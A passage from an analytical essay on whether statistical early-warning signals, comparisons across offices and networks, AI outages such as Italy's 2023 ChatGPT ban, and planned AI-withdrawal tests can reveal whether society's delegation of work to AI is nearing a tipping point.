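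A short record also limits what any detector can find. Boettiger and Hastings cite a theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson about deciding which of two fully specified models produced the data. For a given false-alarm rate, the test that compares how probable the data are under each model has the highest possible detection rate. A neural network could match this test but not beat it. The estimate of 48 recovery times already assumes that the analyst uses nearly all the information in the data about the recovery rate, so a better algorithm couldn't shorten the 12-year windows by much.

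## Can many places stand in for a long record?

A government could look at many offices on the same day instead of watching one office for 12 years. Suppose a hundred similar tax offices each have a settled level of delegation, and random disturbances keep pushing them away from it. If all of them start to recover more slowly, each will on average be further from its settled level, so the offices' levels of delegation will be more spread out on any given day. If the offices don't influence one another, the variance between them is s²/(2k), the same formula as for one office over time.

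Offices may also influence one another, for example when managers copy the office next door. A disturbance that lasts longer then has more time to spread, so neighbouring offices become more alike. Slower recovery should therefore show up in data from a single moment as both greater variance between offices and stronger correlation between neighbours.

### Measuring a single moment

Spatial variance is ordinary variance computed across units instead of over time. For N units, it is the sum of their squared differences from the average, divided by N − 1.

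The usual measure of correlation between neighbours is Moran's I. If d is a unit's difference from the average, then

I = (N/W) × (sum of d × d′ over all neighbouring pairs)/(sum of d²)

where d′ is the neighbour's difference, the sum counts each pair in both directions, and W is the number of terms in it. Moran's I is close to 1 when neighbours are alike and close to −1 when they are opposites.

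Here is an invented example. Six regions lie around a lake, so each borders two others. The table gives the share of decisions that each region delegates to AI, going round the lake:

| | Share delegated (%) | Spatial variance | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20, 22, 19, 21, 18, 20 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Year 5 | 28, 29, 26, 22, 21, 24 | 10.4 | 0.5 |

In year 5 the average is 25, and the differences from it are 3, 4, 1, −3, −4 and −1. Their squares add up to 52, so the spatial variance is 52/5 = 10.4. The products of neighbouring differences are 12, 4, −3, 12, 4 and −3, which add up to 26. Counting each pair twice gives 52, and N/W is 6/12, so Moran's I is 0.5 × 52/52 = 0.5. If the same six shares came in the order 28, 21, 29, 22, 26, 24, the spatial variance would still be 10.4, but Moran's I would be −0.9.

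Both measures rose, as they should if recovery is slowing, but six regions are too few to be sure. Even if the shares were unrelated, Moran's I would typically be about 0.32 above or below its average of −0.2.

### Too little pull and too much

How strongly the regions pull on one another affects both measures. Let y be a region's deviation from its equilibrium and c the strength of the pull from each of its two neighbours:

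dy = −k y dt + c × (sum of the neighbours' deviations − 2y) dt + s dW.

In a ring of very many regions, this gives

spatial variance = s²/(2√(k² + 4kc))

correlation between neighbours = (k + 2c − √(k² + 4kc))/(2c).

The table shows what happens when the recovery rate k falls from 1 to 0.1, with s = 1:

| Pull c | Variance, large ring | Neighbour correlation, large ring | Variance, ring of six |
|---|---|---|---|
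| 0 | 0.5 to 5 | 0 throughout | 0.5 to 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 to 1.67 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

A rise in correlation between places does not by itself show that recovery is slowing. Correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.50 if recovery slows while the pull between places stays at 0.2, but it rises by the same amount if recovery stays the same and the pull grows from 0.2 to 2. Variance falls in the second case, so an analyst should look for a rise in both correlation and variance.

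In the ring of six with a strong pull, the variance hardly changes. The regions pull one another along, so they all drift away from equilibrium together, and comparing them doesn't reveal the drift.

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, found the same limit in simulations of a ring with a fold. Comparing places stopped working once the distance over which places resemble one another was about as long as the ring. When the pull was weak, though, comparing places worked much better under rapid change than a time series did. Time-series indicators worked only if the system adjusted at least ten times as fast as conditions changed, while spatial indicators still had some skill when the two took about equally long.

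That is encouraging for delegation, because AI may overtake an office's staff within a few recovery times. This is too fast for a time series to give warning, but a comparison between offices might still do so. However, Clarke and colleagues assumed that all places were alike and that conditions changed equally everywhere.

### Networks

Firms and occupations aren't arranged in a ring. Global Tipping Points' *Network methods* (2023) points out that an analyst can also treat units as a network when something other than distance connects them. Firms might be linked by supply contracts, and occupations by workers who move between them.

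In *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2024) tested six indicators on 35 networks, 30 of them based on real data. They simulated four kinds of system: units with two stable states, species that help one another, an epidemic, and genes that activate one another. They varied either the strength of the links or an outside stress, which produced ten scenarios that ended in tipping. An indicator succeeded if it rose much more steeply near the tipping point than far from it, or if it fell at first and then rose clearly.

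| Indicator | What it measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the average | 76% |
| Skewness | How lopsided the spread is | 69% |
| Spatial variance | How large the spread is | 54% |
| Moran's I | How alike neighbours are | 48% |
| Kurtosis | How common extreme values are | 42% |

The sixth indicator, the standard deviation, did about as well as the variance. Results from regular grids, which most earlier studies used, were a poor guide to results on networks. Skewness, for example, worked in only two of the ten scenarios on a square grid.

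Differences between units explain much of this. When stress pushes every unit upwards, neighbours push hardest on the units with the most links, so those units move first and the spread grows. When the links weaken instead, all units receive less from their neighbours and become more alike, even as the network approaches collapse. Moran's I often failed because it divides one growing quantity by another.

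MacLaren and colleagues recommend the coefficient of variation for a jump from a low state to a high one, which is the direction that matters for delegation. But when the data are shares, the coefficient depends on whose share the analyst uses. If AI does 10% of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the coefficient is 0.2 for AI's share and about 0.02 for people's share.

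### Permanent differences between units

Software firms use more AI than building firms, and this has nothing to do with how fast either recovers. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that

expected spatial variance = variance of the equilibria + variance from fluctuations.

Only the variance of the fluctuations can grow without limit near a tipping point, but the variance between equilibria is often much larger. If the equilibria of different industries have a variance of 100 and the variance of the fluctuations grows from 2 to 8, the total rises only from 102 to 108. The variance between equilibria can also change by itself, in either direction, which can hide a real signal or create a false one.

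Masuda also found that skewness, kurtosis and Moran's I approach values that depend on the network. A rise would be the warning sign in one network and a fall in another, and an analyst would have to know the network and its dynamics very well to tell which.

One remedy is to subtract each unit's earlier level before comparing units. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, tested this on 40 networks in the same ten scenarios. Their baseline was each unit's average under the five conditions, out of 100, that were furthest from the tipping point. They then checked whether the variance of the differences began to rise more steeply before the first unit tipped. It did in at least 85% of the networks in eight scenarios, and in 60% in the worst one. Without the baseline, the variance passed this test in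 at most 20% of the networks when the links were weakening.

A single snapshot of the whole network gave better warnings than 200 separate measurements of one randomly chosen unit. This is probably because the equilibria moved apart as the tipping point approached, which a snapshot shows even when the fluctuations are small.

But equilibria can move apart without any tipping point. Take the adoption model with J = 0, so that people ignore one another and the recovery rate is always 1. Half the occupations are keen on AI and half are reluctant, and AI improves for both by the same amount:

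| Rise in βb | Keen occupations | Reluctant occupations | Variance after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 36 |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 195 |

The variance rises more and more steeply, just as it does in the successful warnings, although nothing is slowing down. Subtracting a baseline removes differences in where occupations started but not in how they respond. Bandara and colleagues couldn't have found this problem because all their simulations contained a tipping point, so they measured only the hit rate.

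A baseline must also come from a time when the system was far from tipping. For AI use in the United States, that probably means figures from 2023 or earlier, which are hard to compare with today's because the Census question changed.

### Opinions about vaccines

Models of vaccination are closer to delegation, because people in them copy one another. *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points* (Phillips, Anand and Bauch, 2020) simulates a disease like measles in a town of 40,000 people with about 30 contacts each. Every week, each person compares opinions on the vaccine with one contact. If they disagree, the person may change their opinion, depending on how risky the vaccine seems, how many contacts are ill and how strong the pressure to conform is.

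As the perceived risk rose, opinion tipped against the vaccine. Moran's I rose sharply beforehand, but two other indicators did better. These were the number of links between people who disagree and mutual information, which measures how much one person's opinion reveals about a contact's. Mutual information gave the longest warning at 45% of the levels of social pressure tested.

Vaccination coverage always tipped later than opinion, because vaccinated people stay vaccinated when they change their minds. Delegation could have a similar lag, because accountants who come to prefer AI keep their skills for a while. Asking accountants who they work with and what they think of working without AI might therefore give an earlier warning than testing their skills.

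Stronger pressure to conform shortened both this lag and the warning time. At some high levels of pressure, the two best indicators signaled only after opinion had tipped. Phillips and colleagues also averaged 15 to 20 simulated towns before looking for a signal, which removes much of the noise, but a real country provides only one run.

Jentsch, Anand and Bauch (2018) had earlier studied a similar network of opinion and disease in *Spatial correlation as an early warning signal of regime shifts*. *Phase Boundaries and Critical Transitions in Coupled Epidemic–Behavioral Systems* tracks Moran's I in a related model but leaves to later work the question of whether this statistic could warn of real transitions.

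### When everyone uses the same AI models

Most of these studies give each unit independent shocks. This is a poor assumption for delegation. If thousands of firms use the same few AI models, a new release, a price change or a scandal reaches all of them in the same week.

To see the effect, give every unit a recovery rate k, its own shocks of strength s and a shared shock of strength q:

dy = −k y dt + s dW + q dW₀

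where dW differs from unit to unit and dW₀ is the same for all. The units don't influence one another at all. Over time, each has a variance of (s² + q²)/(2k), and any two have a covariance of q²/(2k). Dividing one by the other gives

correlation between any two units = q²/(s² + q²).

The recovery rate has cancelled out. Suppose firms at first use many different systems, so q is zero, and then all move to the same few, until the shared shocks are as strong as each firm's own shocks. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 and the variance doubles, although every firm recovers as fast as before. If the shared shocks become twice as strong as each firm's own, the correlation reaches 0.8 and the variance is five times its original value.

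This would distort any indicator that relies on how units move together over time. *Early warning signs in social-ecological networks* (Suweis and D'Odorico, 2014) used the largest covariance in a network as its indicator. This indicator gave a warning in nearly all simulations when all the units reinforced one another, as firms that encourage each other to delegate would. Rising dependence on the same AI models could increase the largest covariance just as reliably.

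A snapshot is safer in one respect, because a release that raises delegation by 5 percentage points everywhere doesn't change the differences between units, so the spatial variance and Moran's I stay the same. But releases don't affect everyone equally. If a new model raised delegation in year 1 by 7 points in the first three of the six invented regions, where most people work in offices, and by 2 points in the others, the shares would become 27, 29, 26, 23, 20 and 22. The spatial variance would jump from 2 to 11.5 and Moran's I from −0.5 to 0.48, almost the same values as in year 5. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) similarly warns that, in geographic data, persistent noise shared by neighbouring places can look like growing coherence.

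Choosing the wrong links makes this worse. If an analyst counts two hospitals as neighbours because they use the same AI system, Moran's I may rise after every update even if neither hospital responds to the other.

### Removing the shared movement

The simplest correction is to subtract the average of all units at each date. This works for the correlation over time if all units respond equally, but it would change nothing in the lake example, because both measures there already use differences from the average. The analyst would instead have to estimate how strongly each region usually responds to a release and subtract that. These estimates need data from many earlier releases, so the analyst would again need a long record. The estimates also go out of date, because a region that delegates more will probably respond more strongly to the next release.

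Researchers could also compare units that use different AI providers. If one provider's customers fluctuate together and the rest don't, the cause is probably that provider's product. The comparison helps less if rivals release new models at about the same time or if most firms buy from several providers.

Either correction can also remove the warning. In the ring of six regions with a pull of 2, the variance of the regions' average rises tenfold as k falls from 1 to 0.1, while the variance between regions rises by only about 30%. The slowing appears in the regions' shared movement, so subtracting that movement leaves almost nothing to detect. Masuda proves that in a network where every unit is alike and has the same number of links, the variance between units stays finite all the way to the tipping point.

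An analyst could instead study the average's autocorrelation over time. Stronger shared shocks don't change it, but measuring it still requires a long record.

### How much waiting a snapshot saves

An analyst who tracks one unit needs about 50 recovery times in each window to detect a doubling of the variance. With n independent units, an estimate of the variance has a relative error of about √(2/n), so the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates has an error of about √(4/n). Doubling the variance raises this logarithm by ln 2 = 0.69, which is twice the error when n is about 33. If an office recovers in three months, two snapshots of about 35 independent, comparable offices could therefore replace two 12-year windows on one office. The snapshots would still have to be far enough apart for conditions to have changed.

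Offices that influence one another provide less information than the same number of independent offices. If the offices form a large ring, an analyst would need about 60 of them when neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, and about 160 when it is 0.8. The fifty American states would be too few in either case, and they also differ in their industries and laws.

Having many places helps less as the tipping point approaches. According to Masuda, the fluctuations of all units are then multiples of a single random movement, and the spatial variance is proportional to the square of that movement. The typical error is therefore √2 times the expected value, whether the network has 20 units or 2,000. In 38% of snapshots, the variance would be less than a quarter of its expected value. Averaging 50 snapshots would reduce the error to 20%, but only if they were several recovery times apart, and recovery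 is slow near the tipping point.

The offices of one tax authority are probably the best to compare, because they do the same work under the same rules. But they are also likely to run the same AI system and get each new version on the same day. Offices in different countries would be more independent of one another but much harder to compare.

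## Do outages reveal how well society recovers?

An AI outage has a known start, so researchers can time the recovery directly instead of inferring it from years of small fluctuations or from differences between offices. Boulton and colleagues did something similar when they timed how long interest in electric cars took to fade after news events.

The best evidence that this works comes from laboratory experiments on yeast, by Dai and colleagues (2012), and on cyanobacteria, which Veraart, Faassen and colleagues describe in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012). In both experiments, populations recovered more slowly the closer they were to collapse. Dai and colleagues also located the yeast's tipping point experimentally and found that ordinary fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer near it. Jeff Gore, whose students ran the yeast experiment, told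 MIT News that this is very hard to prove in the wild.

### Estimating the recovery rate

Suppose an office's AI system fails and the staff complete 40% less work than usual. Two days later, with the system still down, they complete 10% less. If the shortfall shrinks exponentially, then 10 = 40 × exp(−2k), so

k = ln(40/10)/2 = 0.69 per day.

The size of the shock cancels out, since a shortfall that shrinks from 20% to 5% in two days gives the same rate.

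One large disturbance can make a long period of observation unnecessary. If the office's output normally varies by about 2 percentage points from day to day, the estimate of 0.69 has a typical error of about 0.1. With only ordinary fluctuations, an analyst would need about 130 days of data for the same precision. Those fluctuations would also come from staff using AI, so they would show little about how well the staff cope without it.

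The calculation assumes that the shortfall eventually disappears. If the staff always remain at least 5% below normal without AI, only the part of the shortfall above 5% shrinks, from 35 points to 5, and the rate is ln(35/5)/2 = 0.97. Distinguishing full recovery from partial recovery takes at least one later measurement.

It also assumes a small disturbance. In the equation dx/dt = a − x² with a = 1, the true recovery rate is 2. A deviation that shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 below the stable equilibrium gives an estimate of 1.78, but one that shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4 gives 1.00, because the system starts close to the unstable equilibrium, where the pull back is weak. An analyst who compared a small outage with a later one four times as large would conclude that recovery had slowed by almost half, even though the true rate was the same.

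### Three recoveries in one outage

An outage sets off three separate recoveries:

| Recovery | What to measure | What a fast recovery shows |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers restore the service | Error rates, complaints | The provider repairs faults quickly |
| People adapt to working without it | Output and mistakes during the outage | People can still take the work back |
| People return to the service | Use after the repair | Delegation is stable |

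Providers mostly publish how the service recovered, not how its users did. For example, GitHub (2026) describes an outage of its coding assistant, Copilot, on 13 January. A configuration error during a model update caused it, and engineers ended the main outage after 46 minutes by undoing the change. Problems at OpenAI, which supplied a model, delayed full recovery by another 35 minutes. The timeline doesn't show whether programmers lost an hour's work or hardly noticed.

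An industry's quick return to AI after a failure shows that its dependence on AI is stable, but it can easily be mistaken for human resilience. In the adoption model with βJ = 6 and βb = −3, the recovery rate is 0.61 whether an industry has settled at 93% delegation or at 7%. At 93%, if a failure persuades a few firms to go back to human work, they soon return to AI because most of their rivals still use it.

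A short outage may not test how well society recovers. Use drops to zero because nobody can log in, and it resumes when the service does, without people having reconsidered whether to rely on AI. An outage disturbs people's choices only if it lasts long enough for them to cancel contracts, hire staff or discover that they prefer to work without AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The longest well-studied interruption began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Italians regained access four weeks later. Two teams studied how the ban affected programmers who use GitHub, a platform that records every change to the public code it hosts.

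*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. It found no significant overall effect on output, but Italians' daily chance of closing a reported problem fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This advantage then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been holding these users back with its mistakes or distracting them.

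*Beyond Code* (2025) follows 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Its measure of productivity adds up new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge changes. During the ban, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to similar users in the other two countries, and afterwards it returned to about its earlier level. The weekly estimates, relative to the last week before the ban, are less tidy:

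| Week | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| 1 (ban) | −7.9% |
| 2 (ban) | −2.9% |
| 3 (ban) | −0.7% |
| 4 (ban) | −7.4% |
| 5 (access restored) | −1.3% |
| 6 | −2.0% |
| 7 | +0.6% |
| 8 | +5.8% |

The first three weeks look like the expected pattern of recovery, at a rate of about 1.2 per week, but the fourth week shows a relapse. Each figure has a typical error of three to five percentage points, so both the recovery and the relapse could be chance. Even with tens of thousands of programmers, the disturbance was too small to give a usable recovery rate.

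*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that programmers' output returned to normal after an initial disruption. Their later analysis finds no overall drop in output, and so no recovery to measure.

Some Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, which can both hide a user's location. Copilot also remained available, although *Beyond Code* finds no clear sign that programmers switched to it. Any recovery in output during the ban would therefore reflect both people who adapted to working without AI and people who found another way to use it.

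Investors seem to have expected some firms to suffer. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about future profits and how long the ban would last, not how well the firms' staff were coping.

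ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so few programmers could have lost much skill by relying on it. The Italian results are most useful as a baseline. A similar ban now would affect people who have relied on much better AI for years. If it caused a larger drop or a slower recovery, that would suggest their ability to work without AI had declined.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

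Accidental outages are shorter but more frequent. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading in American shares declined when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, that the study covers eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, but the decline appeared only about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

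*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading volume among retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6% during the outages. The drop disappeared when He treated each outage as if it had happened a day earlier, so it probably wasn't a coincidence.

The fall from 10% to 5.6% doesn't show that investors became less dependent, because the first figure covers all investors, the second covers only private ones, and the two periods overlap. Investors could turn to other AI services during an outage, so both figures may understate how much they rely on AI.

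A drop in trading during outages doesn't necessarily mean that people traded worse. In He's data, prices became about 9% less volatile during outages, and investors seemed to disagree more. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes related research in which private investors' trades usually followed how an AI system would interpret the news, but stopped doing so during outages. People's own judgement apparently had more effect on the market while ChatGPT was down.

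These studies show that people were using AI and roughly how much difference it made. They compare average trading during outages with trading at other times, so they don't measure a recovery rate. Most of the outages probably ended before investors could have changed how they worked.

### CrowdStrike, Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft

Larger failures should reveal more about falling back on manual work. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most American airlines were close to normal within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its crew-scheduling software couldn't keep up with the changes, and staff had to sort out much of the backlog by hand.

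This comparison is useful because similar companies faced the same disturbance on the same day. But the number of cancelled flights depended both on how fast engineers repaired the computers and on how well staff managed in the meantime. The CrowdStrike outage was also a failure of ordinary software, so Delta's five-day recovery is weak evidence about dependence on AI.

An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 disrupted many websites and apps for most of a day. The following month, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries website traffic, took ChatGPT offline. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts news reports of how strongly workers turned out to rely on ChatGPT. Such reports can show that dependence exists, but they are anecdotes and don't provide a baseline for comparison with the next outage.

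The largest outage of 2026 was probably Microsoft's in November. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft's Global Outage May Be Worse Than Amazon's Or Crowdstrike's, Expert Says* (2026), it began around midday on a Thursday, affected email, cloud and AI services, and had not ended by Friday morning. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that it affected police departments, schools and governments, among others. The US aviation regulator, Chase and Apple also had failures at about the same time, and Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Americans sent 6.4 million complaints to the website Downdetector within a week.

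Complaints show how many people noticed a failure, and they stop when engineers fix it or people get tired of complaining. Costs don't measure resilience well either. Haranas cites an estimate that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average, but this depends on how much of the business runs through the failed system and how well its staff cope. To measure the fallback to manual work, someone would have to count the police reports, lessons or benefit payments that people completed without the system. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for any of these failures.

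### Why outages are hard to compare

The outages in He's study lasted 101 minutes on average. At the relearning rate in Lambiotte's model, people would regain less than 1% of a lost skill in that much working time, compared with about 55% in the four weeks of the Italian ban. A short outage can therefore show how much skill people still have, but not how quickly they could regain what they have lost.

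Outages may also come too close together to show how well society recovers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports that four major AI apps had 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Ookla, an internet measurement company, counts a day as seriously disrupted if an app receives more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, or one every 2.3 days on average. If a team takes three days to settle into working without Claude, it will rarely finish recovering before something changes again.

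People also prepare for outages. After a bad one, a company may sign a contract with a second AI provider so that its output recovers faster the next time, even if its staff have become less able to work unaided. An outage that affects several providers at once is a better test. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) calls unusual. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* (The National CIO Review) adds that Gemini reportedly had problems too, which left companies with fewer AI services to switch to. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes the design of a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that separates outages of this kind from those that affect one provider.

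Other preparation does make people more resilient. For example, a hospital might start keeping paper forms and rehearsing their use. Frequent failures could even keep a few people in practice, as temporary unavailability does in Lambiotte's model. An analyst who sees faster recovery would have to find out whether the company had bought another AI system or trained its staff.

### Taking AI away on purpose

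A planned test avoids many of these problems because the researchers choose when it starts, how long it lasts and what people work on. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, mostly students, to work without them for four consecutive working days. The participants recorded in diaries each time they wanted to use a model.

Some participants asked other people for help, although they worried about being a burden, and two found this more useful than asking AI. Others accepted lower standards or worked overtime. Several put tasks off until the study was over, and one said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Putting tasks off makes output hard to interpret, because it exaggerates the shortfall during the test and produces a burst of extra work afterwards.

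Refusal to take part is a bigger problem. In an experiment by METR (2026), programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Such a test loses the most dependent people and tasks first. If it were repeated every year, growing dependence could therefore make the results look better, so researchers should also record how many people refuse.

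A tax authority could avoid this by making the test part of the job. Every six months, it could choose 25 teams at random and switch off their AI for two weeks. The teams would work on a standard set of old cases with known answers, so they couldn't postpone the hard ones and their mistakes wouldn't harm taxpayers. Each test would use new teams, because teams that had already practised would do better.

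The authority should compare the results with a fixed standard, such as the number of cases a team could complete correctly before it had AI. If it used current output with AI as the standard, better AI would make people look worse. A team that completes 60 cases a day without AI would be 40% below the standard if it completes 100 with AI, and 60% below if better AI raises that to 150.

Here are some possible results, with output before AI set at 100:

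| Result | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Recovery rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 60 | 90 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Later test, slower recovery | 60 | 80 | 98 | 0.35 |
| Later test, larger drop | 40 | 85 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Later test, lasting loss | 60 | 79 | 85 | 0.69 |

Slower recovery after a drop of the same size would suggest falling resilience. With 25 teams whose daily output varies independently by about 10 points, the fall in the recovery rate from 0.69 to 0.35 would be about three times its typical error. A larger drop with the same recovery rate means staff are out of practice but can still catch up. The lasting loss is the most worrying result for human influence, because the authority could no longer take back all its work within two weeks. This wouldn't be visible from the recovery rate alone.

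However, a test that forbids AI can't show how close delegation is to a fold. In the models of skill loss, the fold comes from the feedback between delegation and skill, and forbidding AI removes that feedback. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, skills would recover during the test at the same rate, 0.05, however near the fold was.

To detect the fold, researchers would have to let people choose again. In offices that use little AI, they could encourage extra use for a short time, then stop and measure how quickly use falls back. In the adoption model with βJ = 6, if people reconsider once a month on average, a small increase halves in about five weeks at βb = −3 and in about eleven weeks at βb = −2.65, which is closer to the fold. At βb = −2.65, the increase has to stay well below 16 percentage points, which would be enough to tip the industry.

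In offices that already use AI for nearly everything, researchers could withdraw it from a few teams, let them decide whether to take it back, and repeat the test over time. If teams took longer to resume using AI in each round, heavy delegation would be losing stability, and a return to human work would be getting easier.
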